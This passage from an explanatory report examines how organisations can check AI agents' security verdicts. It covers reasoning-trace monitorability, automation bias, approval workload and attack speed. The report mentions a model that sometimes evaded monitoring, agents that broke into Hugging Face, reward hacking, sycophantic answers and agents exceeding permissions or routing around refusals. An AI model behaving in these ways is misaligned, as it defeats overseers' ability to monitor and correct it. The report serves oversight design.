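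They then gave another model the problem and the reasoning, but not the clue, and asked it whether the solver had used one. It flagged 99.3 per cent of the runs with clues and correctly cleared 96.2 per cent of the runs without. The 3.8 per cent false-alarm rate would be a burden in a security centre. If 20 of 20,000 daily investigations relied on an improper shortcut, a detector this accurate would probably flag all 20, but it would also wrongly flag about 760 sound investigations.

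The setting also favoured the detector. A special prompt pressed the models to use the clues, which could have made them mention the clues more often. The runs with and without clues used different prompts, whereas a live monitor would have to tell good and bad runs apart under the same prompt. All the models dated from 2025 or earlier.

### Influences that go unmentioned

Bürger and colleagues show that reasoning can omit an important influence even when the model needs it to reach the answer. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked for a diagnosis, then removed one fact at a time and compared the answers. Let $p_1$ be the rate of correct diagnoses with the fact present and $p_0$ the rate without it. The share of correct diagnoses that must have depended on the fact is at least

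$$R = \frac{\max(0,\ p_1 - p_0)}{p_1}.$$

If $\pi$ is the share of correct diagnoses whose reasoning uses the fact, the score is

$$M = \min\left(1, \frac{\pi}{R}\right).$$

A score below 1 means that the reasoning cites the fact less often than the fact must have mattered.

On a thyroid-disease task with ten possible diagnoses, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct answers, and a field called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24 per cent. The model almost never gave either as a reason, so both scores were close to zero. Without written reasoning, its chance of giving the correct diagnosis was below 1 per cent, so it couldn't have worked out the answer first and invented the reasoning afterwards.

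A further experiment inserted the fact only at the point where the model had settled on an answer. The effect was then about 7 per cent of its full size for sex and 14 per cent for the thyroxine field. Most of the fact's influence had therefore come through the written reasoning, even though the fact was not listed there as a reason.

This result probably differs from METR's because the kind of influence was different. METR's hard clues had to be decoded step by step, while a patient's sex can tilt many small judgements without any of them being about sex. Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning to become a reliable guide when a model needs many consecutive steps to process the influence. They have not tested this, and the largest model they studied had 31 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

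Many facts in a security alert could sway an agent's verdict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent dismisses the finance-server alert in 60 per cent of runs when the staff record says the administrator has 20 years' service, and in 45 per cent when that line is missing. Then $R$ is 0.15/0.60, or 0.25. If only 2 per cent of the dismissals cite her long service, $M$ is 0.08. Length of service shouldn't count for much here, since the staff record would look the same if a thief were using her password. A checker who read a single trace would probably not suspect that it had affected the verdict, but the company could find out by running the agent repeatedly with and without the line.

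### Measuring monitorability

Because faithfulness is hard to establish, many researchers now measure monitorability, which is how accurately a monitor can predict some property of an agent's behaviour from what it can read. Bürger and colleagues, following researchers at OpenAI, distinguish three kinds of property. For the finance server, an example of each would be whether the administrator's job title influenced the verdict, whether the agent considered a stolen password, and whether its report describes a search that it never ran. The last is the easiest to check without reading the agent's reasoning, because the evidence trace lists the searches.

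*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes easier ways to measure a reasoning trace's legibility, or how easily a reader can follow it, and its coverage, or how much of the necessary reasoning it contains. A trace can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, "The schedule fits, so this is a backup" is legible but contains very little of the necessary reasoning.

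OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) introduced a set of evaluations and reported that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. OpenAI has since released datasets and code from this work. It promises to report results for future leading reasoning models for as long as such monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy. It says it aims to avoid training strongly on the reasoning text itself.

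The results became less encouraging in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial" and reports it across most output lengths, so shorter reasoning is unlikely to be the whole explanation. According to *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, the decrease appears in OpenAI's standard evaluations. OpenAI also reports that Astra could sometimes evade monitoring, mostly in tests that instructed it to, but that it violated safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall.

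Future designs may weaken monitoring further. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which run some layers repeatedly, allowing more computation between written words. The experts it interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. That would undermine the argument by Korbak and colleagues, which depends on models having to write out long reasoning.

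OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. An organisation that checks verdicts can already use telemetry for this. If a company replaced Sol with Astra, reading the reasoning might detect fewer problems without anyone noticing, but querying the backup scheduler would work as before.

The accuracy of automated monitors that read reasoning also varies by behaviour. In *OwlSight*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to judge whether a reasoning trace shows a behaviour that the user describes. They scored it by multiplying the share of traces with the behaviour that it caught by the share of traces without the behaviour that it cleared. On a scale of 0 to 100, it averaged 69.6 over 11 categories, slightly above the best general-purpose model they tested. A monitor that judged 83 per cent of each group correctly would score about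 the same. OwlSight scored 89 on hallucination (invented content) but only 18 on reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored.

Even an uneven monitor can be useful as an alarm, because an alarm only has to catch some cases to be worth having. Yan and colleagues cite OpenAI's analysis of the 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to that analysis, monitoring the agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This claim is easier to support than a forecast because the analysts already knew what had happened. Closing an alert because the reasoning looks sound requires much more than raising one, since the reasoning might look the same if the verdict were wrong.

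### Finding where an investigation went wrong

A checker can use a reasoning trace whether or not it faithfully shows why the agent reached its verdict. If the agent writes "backups run on Tuesday nights, so this is the backup", the checker has a claim to test and can see the unstated assumption that the scheduled job ran. The checker may do better to look at the main records before reading the trace, so that the trace does not influence what seems relevant. As a similar precaution, AIDA withholds the Strategist's private reasoning from the Adversary.

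Long traces are hard to search for the decisive mistake. Wang, Liao and Wu (2026), in *STAR*, therefore have a diagnosing agent record its work in four stages, each of which a program can audit. The slow-release case could go wrong at any of them:

| Stage | What the agent records | What STAR checks | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence package | Time window, components and numbered evidence | The window includes the start of the trouble, and neighbouring components are covered | The window opens at 14:00, but calls to the bank slowed at 13:55 |
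| Hypothesis set | Possible causes, each tied to evidence | The agent has not fixed on one cause too early | The release is the only candidate |
| Analysis structure | The path from cause to symptom | The links exist, causes come before effects, and telemetry supports each step | The release "caused" a delay that began before it |
| Decision report | Ranked causes, confidence and further tests | The confidence matches the evidence | The agent is 95 per cent confident and proposes no test |

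In this example, the later errors all follow from the first. The agent never saw the bank slow down, so it had little reason to suspect the bank. Correcting only the agent's final confidence would leave the wrong diagnosis in place.

STAR gives the whole record an audit score $S$, a weighted average of its checks. If the score is only slightly too low, STAR repairs the stage with the most serious problem. Otherwise, a model proposes several corrections to each stage, and the agent reruns everything after it. If $\Delta S(s,k)$ is the improvement from correction $k$ at stage $s$, STAR selects

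$$s^* = \min\{s : \max_k \Delta S(s,k) \geq \delta\},$$

the earliest stage at which some correction improves the score by at least $\delta$. If no causal path fits the system map and the telemetry, the agent has to go back and collect more evidence.

Wang, Liao and Wu added STAR to two existing diagnosing agents. With GPT-5, it raised the share of incidents in which the top-ranked cause was correct from 37.2 to 56.2 per cent for one agent and from 23.8 to 48.7 per cent for the other. Those incidents came from injected faults, but the gains were similar on real failures at an electric power information company. STAR named the faulty stage correctly 79 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the stage. These last figures depend partly on GPT-5.2, which judged whether STAR had named the right stage.

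Wang, Liao and Wu also report that a single rerun corrected 61.8 per cent of the first agent's wrong diagnoses on the injected faults, which is hard to reconcile with the accuracy they measured. That many corrections should have raised accuracy from 37.2 to about 76 per cent, but it rose only to 56.2 per cent. They may have counted diagnoses as "corrected" if they passed STAR's audit, even when they were still wrong. The accuracy figures are safer to rely on.

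The agent writes STAR's four stages as part of its output, so a company could require them from a commercial model whose private reasoning trace it never sees. A checker can also use the numbered evidence to test each claim against the records, whether or not that claim led the model to its verdict.

### Does the conclusion follow from the reasoning?

A model sometimes reasons correctly and then gives an answer that contradicts its reasoning. Chang (2026) calls this the "trace-output gap" in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*. In the paper's example, a model identifies a hidden factor that undermines a causal claim and then labels the claim valid. Chang finds the gap especially pronounced when a user presses the model to agree.

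Chang's remedy is a judge that isn't given the right answer. It checks that the required parts of the reasoning are present, are consistent with one another, and support the final label. When a user has suggested an answer, the judge also rejects any response that adopts it against the model's own reasoning, even if the suggestion is right. After repeated failures, the model must list its assumptions and the further evidence that would change its answer.

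Such a test would catch an agent that wrote "I can't tell whether this is a backup or a theft" and then called the finance-server activity harmless. It would not catch an agent that wrongly stated that the administrator's account runs the backup and then drew the natural conclusion. Chang accepts that wrong but consistent reasoning will pass, because he designed the judge to separate errors in reasoning from gaps in knowledge. Under his method, GPT-5.2 withheld judgement less often on questions about what would have happened otherwise, but GPT-3.5 kept failing because it couldn't produce a coherent derivation.

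Models that check reasoning for bad steps may flag too many. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports an experiment in which models reviewed their own earlier answers for blatantly illogical steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 answers in which people had confirmed such an error, but it also raised 40 false alarms on the other 56. A checker could use these flags to decide what to reread, but a flag alone wouldn't justify rejecting a verdict.

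### Persuasive reasoning, wrong verdict

Suppose the agent in the slow-release case considers three possible causes: the new version, the bank and a surge in customers. It rules out a surge because traffic is normal, and the bank because its public status page reports no incident. It notes that the new version adds a fraud check to every payment and that the delay appeared within ten minutes of the release. It recommends a rollback with 90 per cent confidence. The agent has considered alternatives and its conclusion follows from its stated reasoning, so the reasoning would pass a consistency test.

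The checker notices that the agent ruled out the bank solely because of the status page, which may lag behind events. The request traces show that payments are equally slow on servers still running the old version, and that nearly all the extra time comes from calls to the bank. The fraud check adds only 20 milliseconds. The verdict is wrong, and a rollback would not help. The stated reasoning was still useful because it led the checker to the weakest claim.

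### Poor reasoning, right verdict

Now suppose a thief really did log in to the finance server. The agent concludes this is an attack because "payroll staff never work at night" and "38 gigabytes is more than the server holds". Both statements are false. The administrator worked until midnight before the last year-end payroll, and the server's usual backup is 210 gigabytes. But the login came from a device she had never used, the files went to a storage account the company doesn't own, and she confirms by phone that she was asleep.

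The checker should accept the verdict because those records support it, and write them into the case file in place of the agent's reasons. Rejecting the verdict because the argument was bad would leave the thief connected. The company also shouldn't treat the case as evidence that the agent can run without checks, since a rule against night work would produce a false alarm the next time the administrator stayed late.

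However, the stated rule may not have produced the verdict. The agent had the login details, and the unfamiliar device may have influenced it without appearing in its reasoning, as the patient's sex did in the thyroid cases. The company can test this by changing the device to the administrator's usual laptop in a copy of the case and running the agent on it several times. If the agent calls it an attack just as often, the device probably had little effect on the verdict.

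## Can a person check the recommendation well enough?

In the last two cases, the checker reached the right decision by checking the agent's claims against the records. Many organisations count on this when they require a person to approve an agent's recommendations. But people often accept advice without checking it, especially when they are busy and the advice is usually right, and approval given that way doesn't protect against a wrong recommendation.

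### Automation bias and loss of practice

Automation bias is the tendency to adopt a machine's advice without checking it independently. Complacency is a related problem in which people rely on an automated system and stop watching it closely. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on both in aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they explained both by how people allocate attention. An analyst with six other alerts open has little attention left to check a recommendation that already looks complete.

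*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two errors that automation bias causes. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for instance by closing the finance-server alert because the agent calls the activity a backup. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the machine didn't flag. If the thief also logged in to the mail server and the agent didn't mention it, an analyst who read only the agent's report would have no reason to look there.

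Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower effect in *Ironies of Automation*, her 1983 paper on industrial control. Automation leaves the operator to watch a system that seldom fails, which people do badly, and to take over when it does fail. By then the operator's skills have faded from lack of use, and an unusual failure may demand more skill than routine work. An analyst who investigates the finance server every month knows that its backup is about 210 gigabytes. After a year of approving the agent's verdicts, the same analyst might not notice that 38 gigabytes is too little.

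Bilal and colleagues suggest slowing this loss with regular manual exercises, training on replayed incidents, and audits in which people reconstruct why a change was made. They also expect the effects to differ with experience. Junior operators may benefit most from an agent's guidance but be least able to spot a plausible mistake, while wordy explanations take up more of experienced operators' time.

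### Rejecting good advice

People can also rely on a machine too little, an error researchers call disuse. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often cause it. An analyst who has investigated 50 false alarms from an agent may dismiss its next escalation even if the attack is real.

Having a person check an AI's recommendations can make decisions worse. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists earlier studies in which a person working with an AI did worse than the AI alone. In one, people trying to identify fake hotel reviews were right 51.1 per cent of the time by themselves and 74.6 per cent of the time when they saw the AI's advice, while the AI alone was right 87.0 per cent of the time. Because each review was either fake or genuine, the people who saw the advice must have overruled it when it was correct on at least 12 reviews in every 100.

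As an agent improves, a larger share of the recommendations a reviewer rejects are sound. Suppose a reviewer rejects 60 per cent of wrong recommendations and 5 per cent of sound ones. If 10 recommendations in 100 are wrong, the reviewer stops six of them and rejects four or five sound ones. If only two in 100 are wrong, the reviewer stops about one and still rejects about five sound ones. That may be a good trade when the agent recommends closing alerts, because a wrong rejection only takes up an analyst's time. It is a worse trade when the agent recommends cutting off an intruder who is copying files, because a wrong rejection lets the copying continue.

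### Do explanations help people judge advice?

An obvious remedy is to have the AI explain its advice, so that people can accept good advice and reject bad advice. Bansal and colleagues tested this with 1,626 participants, who judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or answered reasoning questions from the American law-school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that blindly following it would bring little benefit. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short written argument.

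On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI was right 84 per cent of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 per cent. Those who also saw an explanation of the answer reached 88 per cent, but the difference was not significant. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, which improved their accuracy when it was right and reduced it when it was wrong. Only 5 per cent of the people whose comments the researchers analysed said they had used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning.

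The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, explaining its answer raised accuracy by 5 per cent. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes there for themselves, so participants learned to rely on it less. They could learn this because the program told them after every review whether they were right. An analyst who approves closing an alert rarely gets such feedback.

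Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. An explanation should therefore reduce blind acceptance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to choose the true exit of a maze from four options. The AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw its route drawn on the maze, and the route passed through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

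Without explanations, people accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes than on easy ones. Explanations that drew the route made no clear difference on easy or medium mazes, but with them people accepted fewer wrong answers on the hardest mazes, which were 50 squares wide. Written directions for the same route ("left, up, right") helped no more than giving no explanation. In a trial with 15 people, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong answer. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from one cent to 50 cents also made people more careful.

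These results suggest that an agent should link to its evidence rather than just describe it. A paragraph saying that the transfer is consistent with a routine backup resembles the written directions, because the analyst still has to do most of the investigation to test it. A link to the scheduler's entry for the backup, showing the account, start time and destination, is closer to the drawn route. The maze task was easier in one respect, because every mistake by the AI was visible. When an agent never requests a record, the analyst sees no sign of the omission.

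Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. For this purpose, it matters little whether the explanation also describes how the model reached the answer. Most explanations in earlier experiments showed which features of a case had influenced the AI. A person can know that a model gave great weight to a defendant's age and still be unable to tell whether its prediction is right.

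The paper lists 29 results from earlier experiments to support the claim. In the five where the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not, and in the remaining three they did equally well without the explanation.

That pattern is a little less convincing than it looks because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. They count a trivia-quiz study among their five successes, but Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, had earlier listed it among the cases where a person and the AI together did not beat the AI alone. The maze studies are better evidence because the researchers themselves varied how easy checking was and predicted most of the effects in advance.

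Fok and Weld also point out that some answers are easier to verify than others. A valid route proves that a maze has a way out, but an invalid one doesn't prove that there is none. Similarly, one record can show that the finance server sent files to a storage account the company doesn't own, but no single record can show that nothing suspicious happened. A person can therefore check a dismissal more easily if the agent has to name a specific harmless cause, such as a particular backup run, and point to its record.

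### Making people think first

Another approach is to make it harder to accept advice without thinking. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong on a quarter of the questions. In the ordinary designs, people saw the advice and its explanation immediately. In three "cognitive forcing" designs, they had to choose their own answer first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it.

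The researchers analysed results from 199 people, who identified the right ingredient to remove as follows:

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Designs that forced people to think meaningfully reduced the harm from wrong advice, but people using them still did much worse when the advice was wrong than people who had no AI. Total accuracy hardly changed, which implies that when the advice was right, people did slightly worse with forcing than without it, at roughly 67 per cent compared with 72. Vasconcelos and colleagues also note that forcing reduced reliance on correct advice.

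The experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer first is the best of the three designs, because the differences between them were not significant. For the finance server, an analyst could read the five results and write down a verdict before seeing the agent's. If the analyst wrote "uncertain", which would be reasonable, the agent's confident "backup" would stand out as something to question. But the analyst has to do much of the work that the agent was supposed to save, so this precaution makes more sense for a few consequential decisions than for every alert.

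In all these experiments, the AI was wrong on between 16 and 35 per cent of the questions. A reviewer whose agent is wrong once in 200 cases has far less reason to stay alert, so the experiments may underestimate how often such a reviewer would approve a recommendation when it is wrong.

### People who work with language models

There is little evidence about security analysts themselves. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews and other qualitative research with 25 people who work in SOCs. Over-reliance on language models was a central concern for them, but the study doesn't establish how often they accept a wrong verdict. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few experiments have tested how displays of confidence and similar signals affect analysts' decisions.

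One field study followed 45 analysts who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), they most often asked what a command meant (31 per cent of queries), and another 22 per cent of queries were about writing or editing text. An analyst who asks what a command means still has to decide whether the alert matters, so the study provides little evidence about analysts who receive a finished verdict. For operations more broadly, Bilal and colleagues found no study devoted to how people work with a language-model agent over a long period.

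More direct measurements come from permission prompts, where an agent asks its user to allow an action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested how well people blocked proposed actions that went beyond what the task required. Participants who reviewed actions as they came up approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw (40.3 per cent). Among the first 94 participants, permission rules that people wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case review did, although only 16 people were asked to write rules.

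Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in actual products show only a raw command on one line.

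A long record of approvals is weak evidence that people trust an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that they may keep approving from habit, fatigue or the need to get on with their work. Refusals are also a problem, according to the study, because agents are designed to look for another route after one. If an engineer refuses to let the agent isolate the finance server because payroll has to run, the agent might propose disabling the server's network port, which would also stop payroll. A refusal should therefore state the outcome to avoid as well as the command being refused.

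### The arithmetic of approval

Even a careful reviewer needs time. If $k$ people review requests, each can spend a fraction $f$ of the hour on them, and $\lambda$ requests arrive per hour, the time available for each request is

$$t = \frac{60\,k f}{\lambda} \text{ minutes}.$$

If a proper check takes $m$ minutes and $t$ is less than $m$, reviewers have to let requests wait, leave some unchecked, or approve them without a proper check. The last option is the easiest when reviewers are under pressure to clear the queue, so approval becomes a formality.

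In the earlier example of 20,000 harmless alerts a day, an agent with AIDA's false-alarm rate escalates about 235, or roughly ten an hour, and recommends dismissing the rest, about 824 an hour. Suppose three analysts are on duty, each can spend 70 per cent of the hour on reviews, and a real check takes ten minutes.

| What the analysts review | Requests per hour | Time for each | Analysts needed for ten-minute checks |
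|---|---|---|---|
| Escalations | 10 | 12.6 minutes | 3 |
| Dismissals | 824 | 9 seconds | 197 |

Three analysts can check the escalations properly, with little time to spare. They can't do the same for the dismissals, because they would have only nine seconds for each, which is barely long enough to read the agent's summary. Better presentation of the evidence would help, but even if it cut a check to one minute, the company would need 20 analysts on duty around the clock. Requiring a person to approve every dismissal would therefore achieve very little here. The company could instead have people examine a sample and use automated checks for the rest.

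Averages also understate the workload in the worst hours. If a failing network switch sets off 60 escalations in an hour, the same three analysts have about two minutes for each. An attacker may be active during that hour and would benefit from the analysts being busy.

A company can see from its own records whether approvals have become a formality. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. If opening the scheduler's history takes two minutes and half the approvals arrive within 15 seconds, reviewers are giving those approvals without opening it. A slow approval is weaker evidence, since the reviewer may have been doing something else. A low rejection rate is also ambiguous, because reviewers may not be checking or the agent's proposals may be good.

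The same paper describes a more direct test, in which the company sends reviewers proposals that contain a serious mistake and blocks the action before it takes effect. If reviewers approve most of these proposals, the agent in practice has more autonomy than the company's policy allows.

Grouping requests can reduce the load. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes products that ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of every step. In the slow-release case, an engineer could approve one plan to roll back the payment service instead of 20 commands. This saves time only if the plan is specific. A plan to "restore normal performance" would give the agent permission for steps nobody has seen.

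### The review bundle

Bilal and colleagues propose that reviewers should receive a structured bundle instead of a chat transcript. They write it as

$$\mathcal{R} = (\Delta,\ \text{Pre},\ \text{Checks},\ \text{Canary},\ \text{Rollback},\ \text{Ptrs}(E)),$$

where $\Delta$ is the proposed change and $\text{Ptrs}(E)$ are pointers into the evidence trace. For the slow-release case, it might contain the following:

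| Part | Content for the payment service |
|---|---|
| Change | Replace the new version with the previous one on all 20 servers |
| Preconditions | The previous version can read orders stored since 14:00 |
| Completed checks | A test copy of the previous version read 500 recent orders without errors |
| Staged rollout (canary) | Change one server, wait ten minutes, then change the rest |
| Rollback triggers | Restore the new version if more than 1 per cent of payments fail |
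| Evidence pointers | Payment times on servers running each version, and times of calls to the bank |

The bundle makes several facts easy to verify. The danger in this case was that the old version might not read the new orders, and an engineer can open the test result to check. The last row also points to the measurements that would show whether the bank is at fault. If the agent had linked only to the time of the release, the engineer could still have seen how little evidence supported the diagnosis.

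However, the formula has no separate place for doubts or for evidence against the diagnosis. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that a good approval depends on whether the bundle shows uncertainty and failed checks, so an organisation would benefit from adding both. Like the evidence trace, the pointers are also limited to records that the agent requested.

The bundle is also poorly suited to closing an alert. There is no system change to stage or undo, so little of the bundle applies except the pointers. Someone reviewing a dismissal would instead need the harmless explanation, the record that establishes it, the sources the agent searched, and any gaps in their coverage.

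Bilal and colleagues report no test of the bundle on people, and they caution that it doesn't guarantee good approvals. A test could borrow the design of *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), in which 80 volunteers each approved or denied 12 actions proposed by an agent. Each volunteer used one of four screens. Two of the screens showed the same facts, but one listed past events in time order and the other linked them to the consequences of the proposed action, so any difference between those two groups would come from how the facts were arranged. Researchers could give on-call engineers the same facts as either a transcript or a bundle, plant mistakes in some proposals, and count how many wrong changes the engineers approve and how many sound ones they reject.

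### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require some organisations to take these problems into account. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

The article also names automation bias. It requires that overseers be able to remain aware that they may rely too much on a system's output, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for decisions that people make. That is a modest requirement given the experiments, because awareness alone wouldn't give the three analysts more than nine seconds for each dismissal or make a missing record easier to notice. Article 26 separately requires organisations that use such systems to assign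 oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and support could reasonably include enough time.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a specific check in only one situation. If a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face, at least two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. For other high-risk systems, providers and users have to work out for themselves what effective oversight involves.

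Many of the agents discussed here will fall outside these duties. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure and of electricity, gas and water supply, but its recitals exclude components used solely for cybersecurity. An agent that helps keep an electricity network running safely might qualify, but one that only investigates security alerts at the finance company probably would not, and neither would one that manages an online shop's releases.

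The duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but an EU amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, including critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as machinery and medical devices.

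## When is a check worth the delay?

Checking an agent's recommendation can prevent a wrong action, but it also delays a right one. If a thief is copying files from the finance server, spending ten minutes confirming the theft gives the thief ten more minutes. If the transfer is harmless, the check may keep the company from cutting off a healthy machine just before payroll. Whether to check first depends on how fast attackers move, how long the check takes and how much harm a mistake would do.

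### How fast do attackers move?

Most published figures come from companies that investigate break-ins and sell products to prevent them. These companies have a commercial reason to stress speed, and their cases come largely from their own customers.

CrowdStrike (2026), which sells endpoint security and managed threat hunting, measures "breakout time", the time from an intruder's first access to their move to another system. Among criminal groups, it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. The average was almost two hours in 2018, according to *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* (2026), a Russian article on the speed of automated attacks.

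Data theft can follow soon after an intruder first gains access. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software and incident response, covers more than 750 incidents in its *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) and gives 72 minutes from first access to theft in the fastest cases. KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) explains that these cases are the fastest quarter of intrusions, and that the figure for that quarter was 285 minutes a year earlier.

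An intruder with the right account can be much quicker. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a group that stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account. The group didn't need to break into other machines because the account already gave it access to the victim's cloud applications. Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, studied 27 infections by password-stealing programs. Attackers logged in with the stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after infection, according to Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* (2026).

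Attackers now use agents too. In October 2026, CrowdStrike described four groups that let AI agents make decisions and run commands, and said such agents often reach their goal within an hour (Mynavi News, *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは。クラウドストライクが解明*, 2026). Microsoft linked an AI attack tool to an intrusion at an internet provider, in which the attacker planted remote-control programs on three servers within 13 minutes (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers*, 2026).

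Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) reports much slower attacks. Sophos sells managed detection and incident response, and 84 per cent of its 661 cases came from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. Intruders took a median of 3.4 hours to go after Active Directory, which controls accounts on a Windows network, and about 79 hours to steal data. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises investigations by Mandiant, Google Cloud's incident-response business, reports that intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days overall, and 122 days in cases of espionage or of North Koreans working under cover as IT staff.

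*M-Trends 2026* also reports that the median time between one group gaining access and handing it to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial infection, so this figure measures how soon the second group could start work rather than how soon it did any harm.

Sophos and Kutscher both saw little sign that AI had changed the break-ins of 2025. CrowdStrike's account of attacking agents covers May to August 2026, so it doesn't contradict them, but the slower figures may already be out of date.

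A decision about delay should measure time from the alert rather than from the break-in. In Sophos' cases, the theft typically happened just under two hours before anyone detected the attack, so a ten-minute check after detection would have done far less harm than one during the theft.

### How long do checks take?

People are slow to respond even when they know someone is timing them. Cyberbit (2026), which sells simulated attacks as training, found that security teams took a median of 62 minutes to detect an attack and another 71 minutes to make their first response. A Dutch institute that handles reports of software flaws was also slow to respond to a real attack in September 2026. According to *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт*, it detected the intrusion in 19 minutes, then needed 19 hours to prepare a first response and nine more to contain the attack. These delays presumably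 include time spent finding the right person and agreeing on what to do, so a quicker check would remove only part of them.

Automated checks take seconds. An entire AIDA investigation averaged 12.7 seconds, and checking evidence that a system already holds can take far less. Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026), in *SENTINEL-RL*, time each step of a system that looks for intruders moving between machines with stolen accounts. It works as follows:

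1. An alert goes off when one machine makes 25 logins within ten seconds.
2. A program extracts the part of the login network within two links of that machine and compresses it into 64 numbers.
3. A policy trained by trial and error uses those numbers to choose which source to query next, or to end the investigation with a verdict. It can't give a verdict until it has corroborating evidence from at least two sources.
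4. A "critic" verifies that the proposed action cites enough evidence.
5. A small language model writes an explanation for the analyst.

| Step | Median time |
|---|---|
| Raising the alert | 2.31 seconds |
| Extracting and compressing the network, choosing an action | 0.17 seconds |
| Verifying the cited evidence | 0.07 seconds |
| Writing the explanation | 3.78 seconds |
| Total | 6.33 seconds |

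Verification accounts for about 1 per cent of the total. Writing the explanation takes 60 per cent, and a system allowed to act alone could write it after acting.

The 0.07 seconds for verification probably covers only checking evidence already in hand, because the listed steps add up to the full 6.33 seconds and leave no time for querying the two required sources. Vallabhaneni and colleagues also don't report how many wrong verdicts the critic catches, so readers can see how long the check takes but not how useful it is.

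The rest of the timing has limits too. The team used login records that Los Alamos National Laboratory published in 2015, and ran everything on one 32-core computer. It tested the alert with an artificial stream of ten logins a second, so most of the 2.31 seconds was spent waiting for 25 logins to arrive. The 6.3 seconds ends when the recommendation appears on the analyst's screen, so it excludes human approval, although the paper's abstract says it is included.

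### A rule for deciding

Suppose an agent reports an attack and recommends isolating a server. Let $p$ be the probability that the verdict is right, $W$ the loss from acting on a wrong verdict, and $d$ the damage a real attack does each minute. The check takes $t$ minutes, costs $c$ to run, and catches a share $s$ of wrong verdicts.

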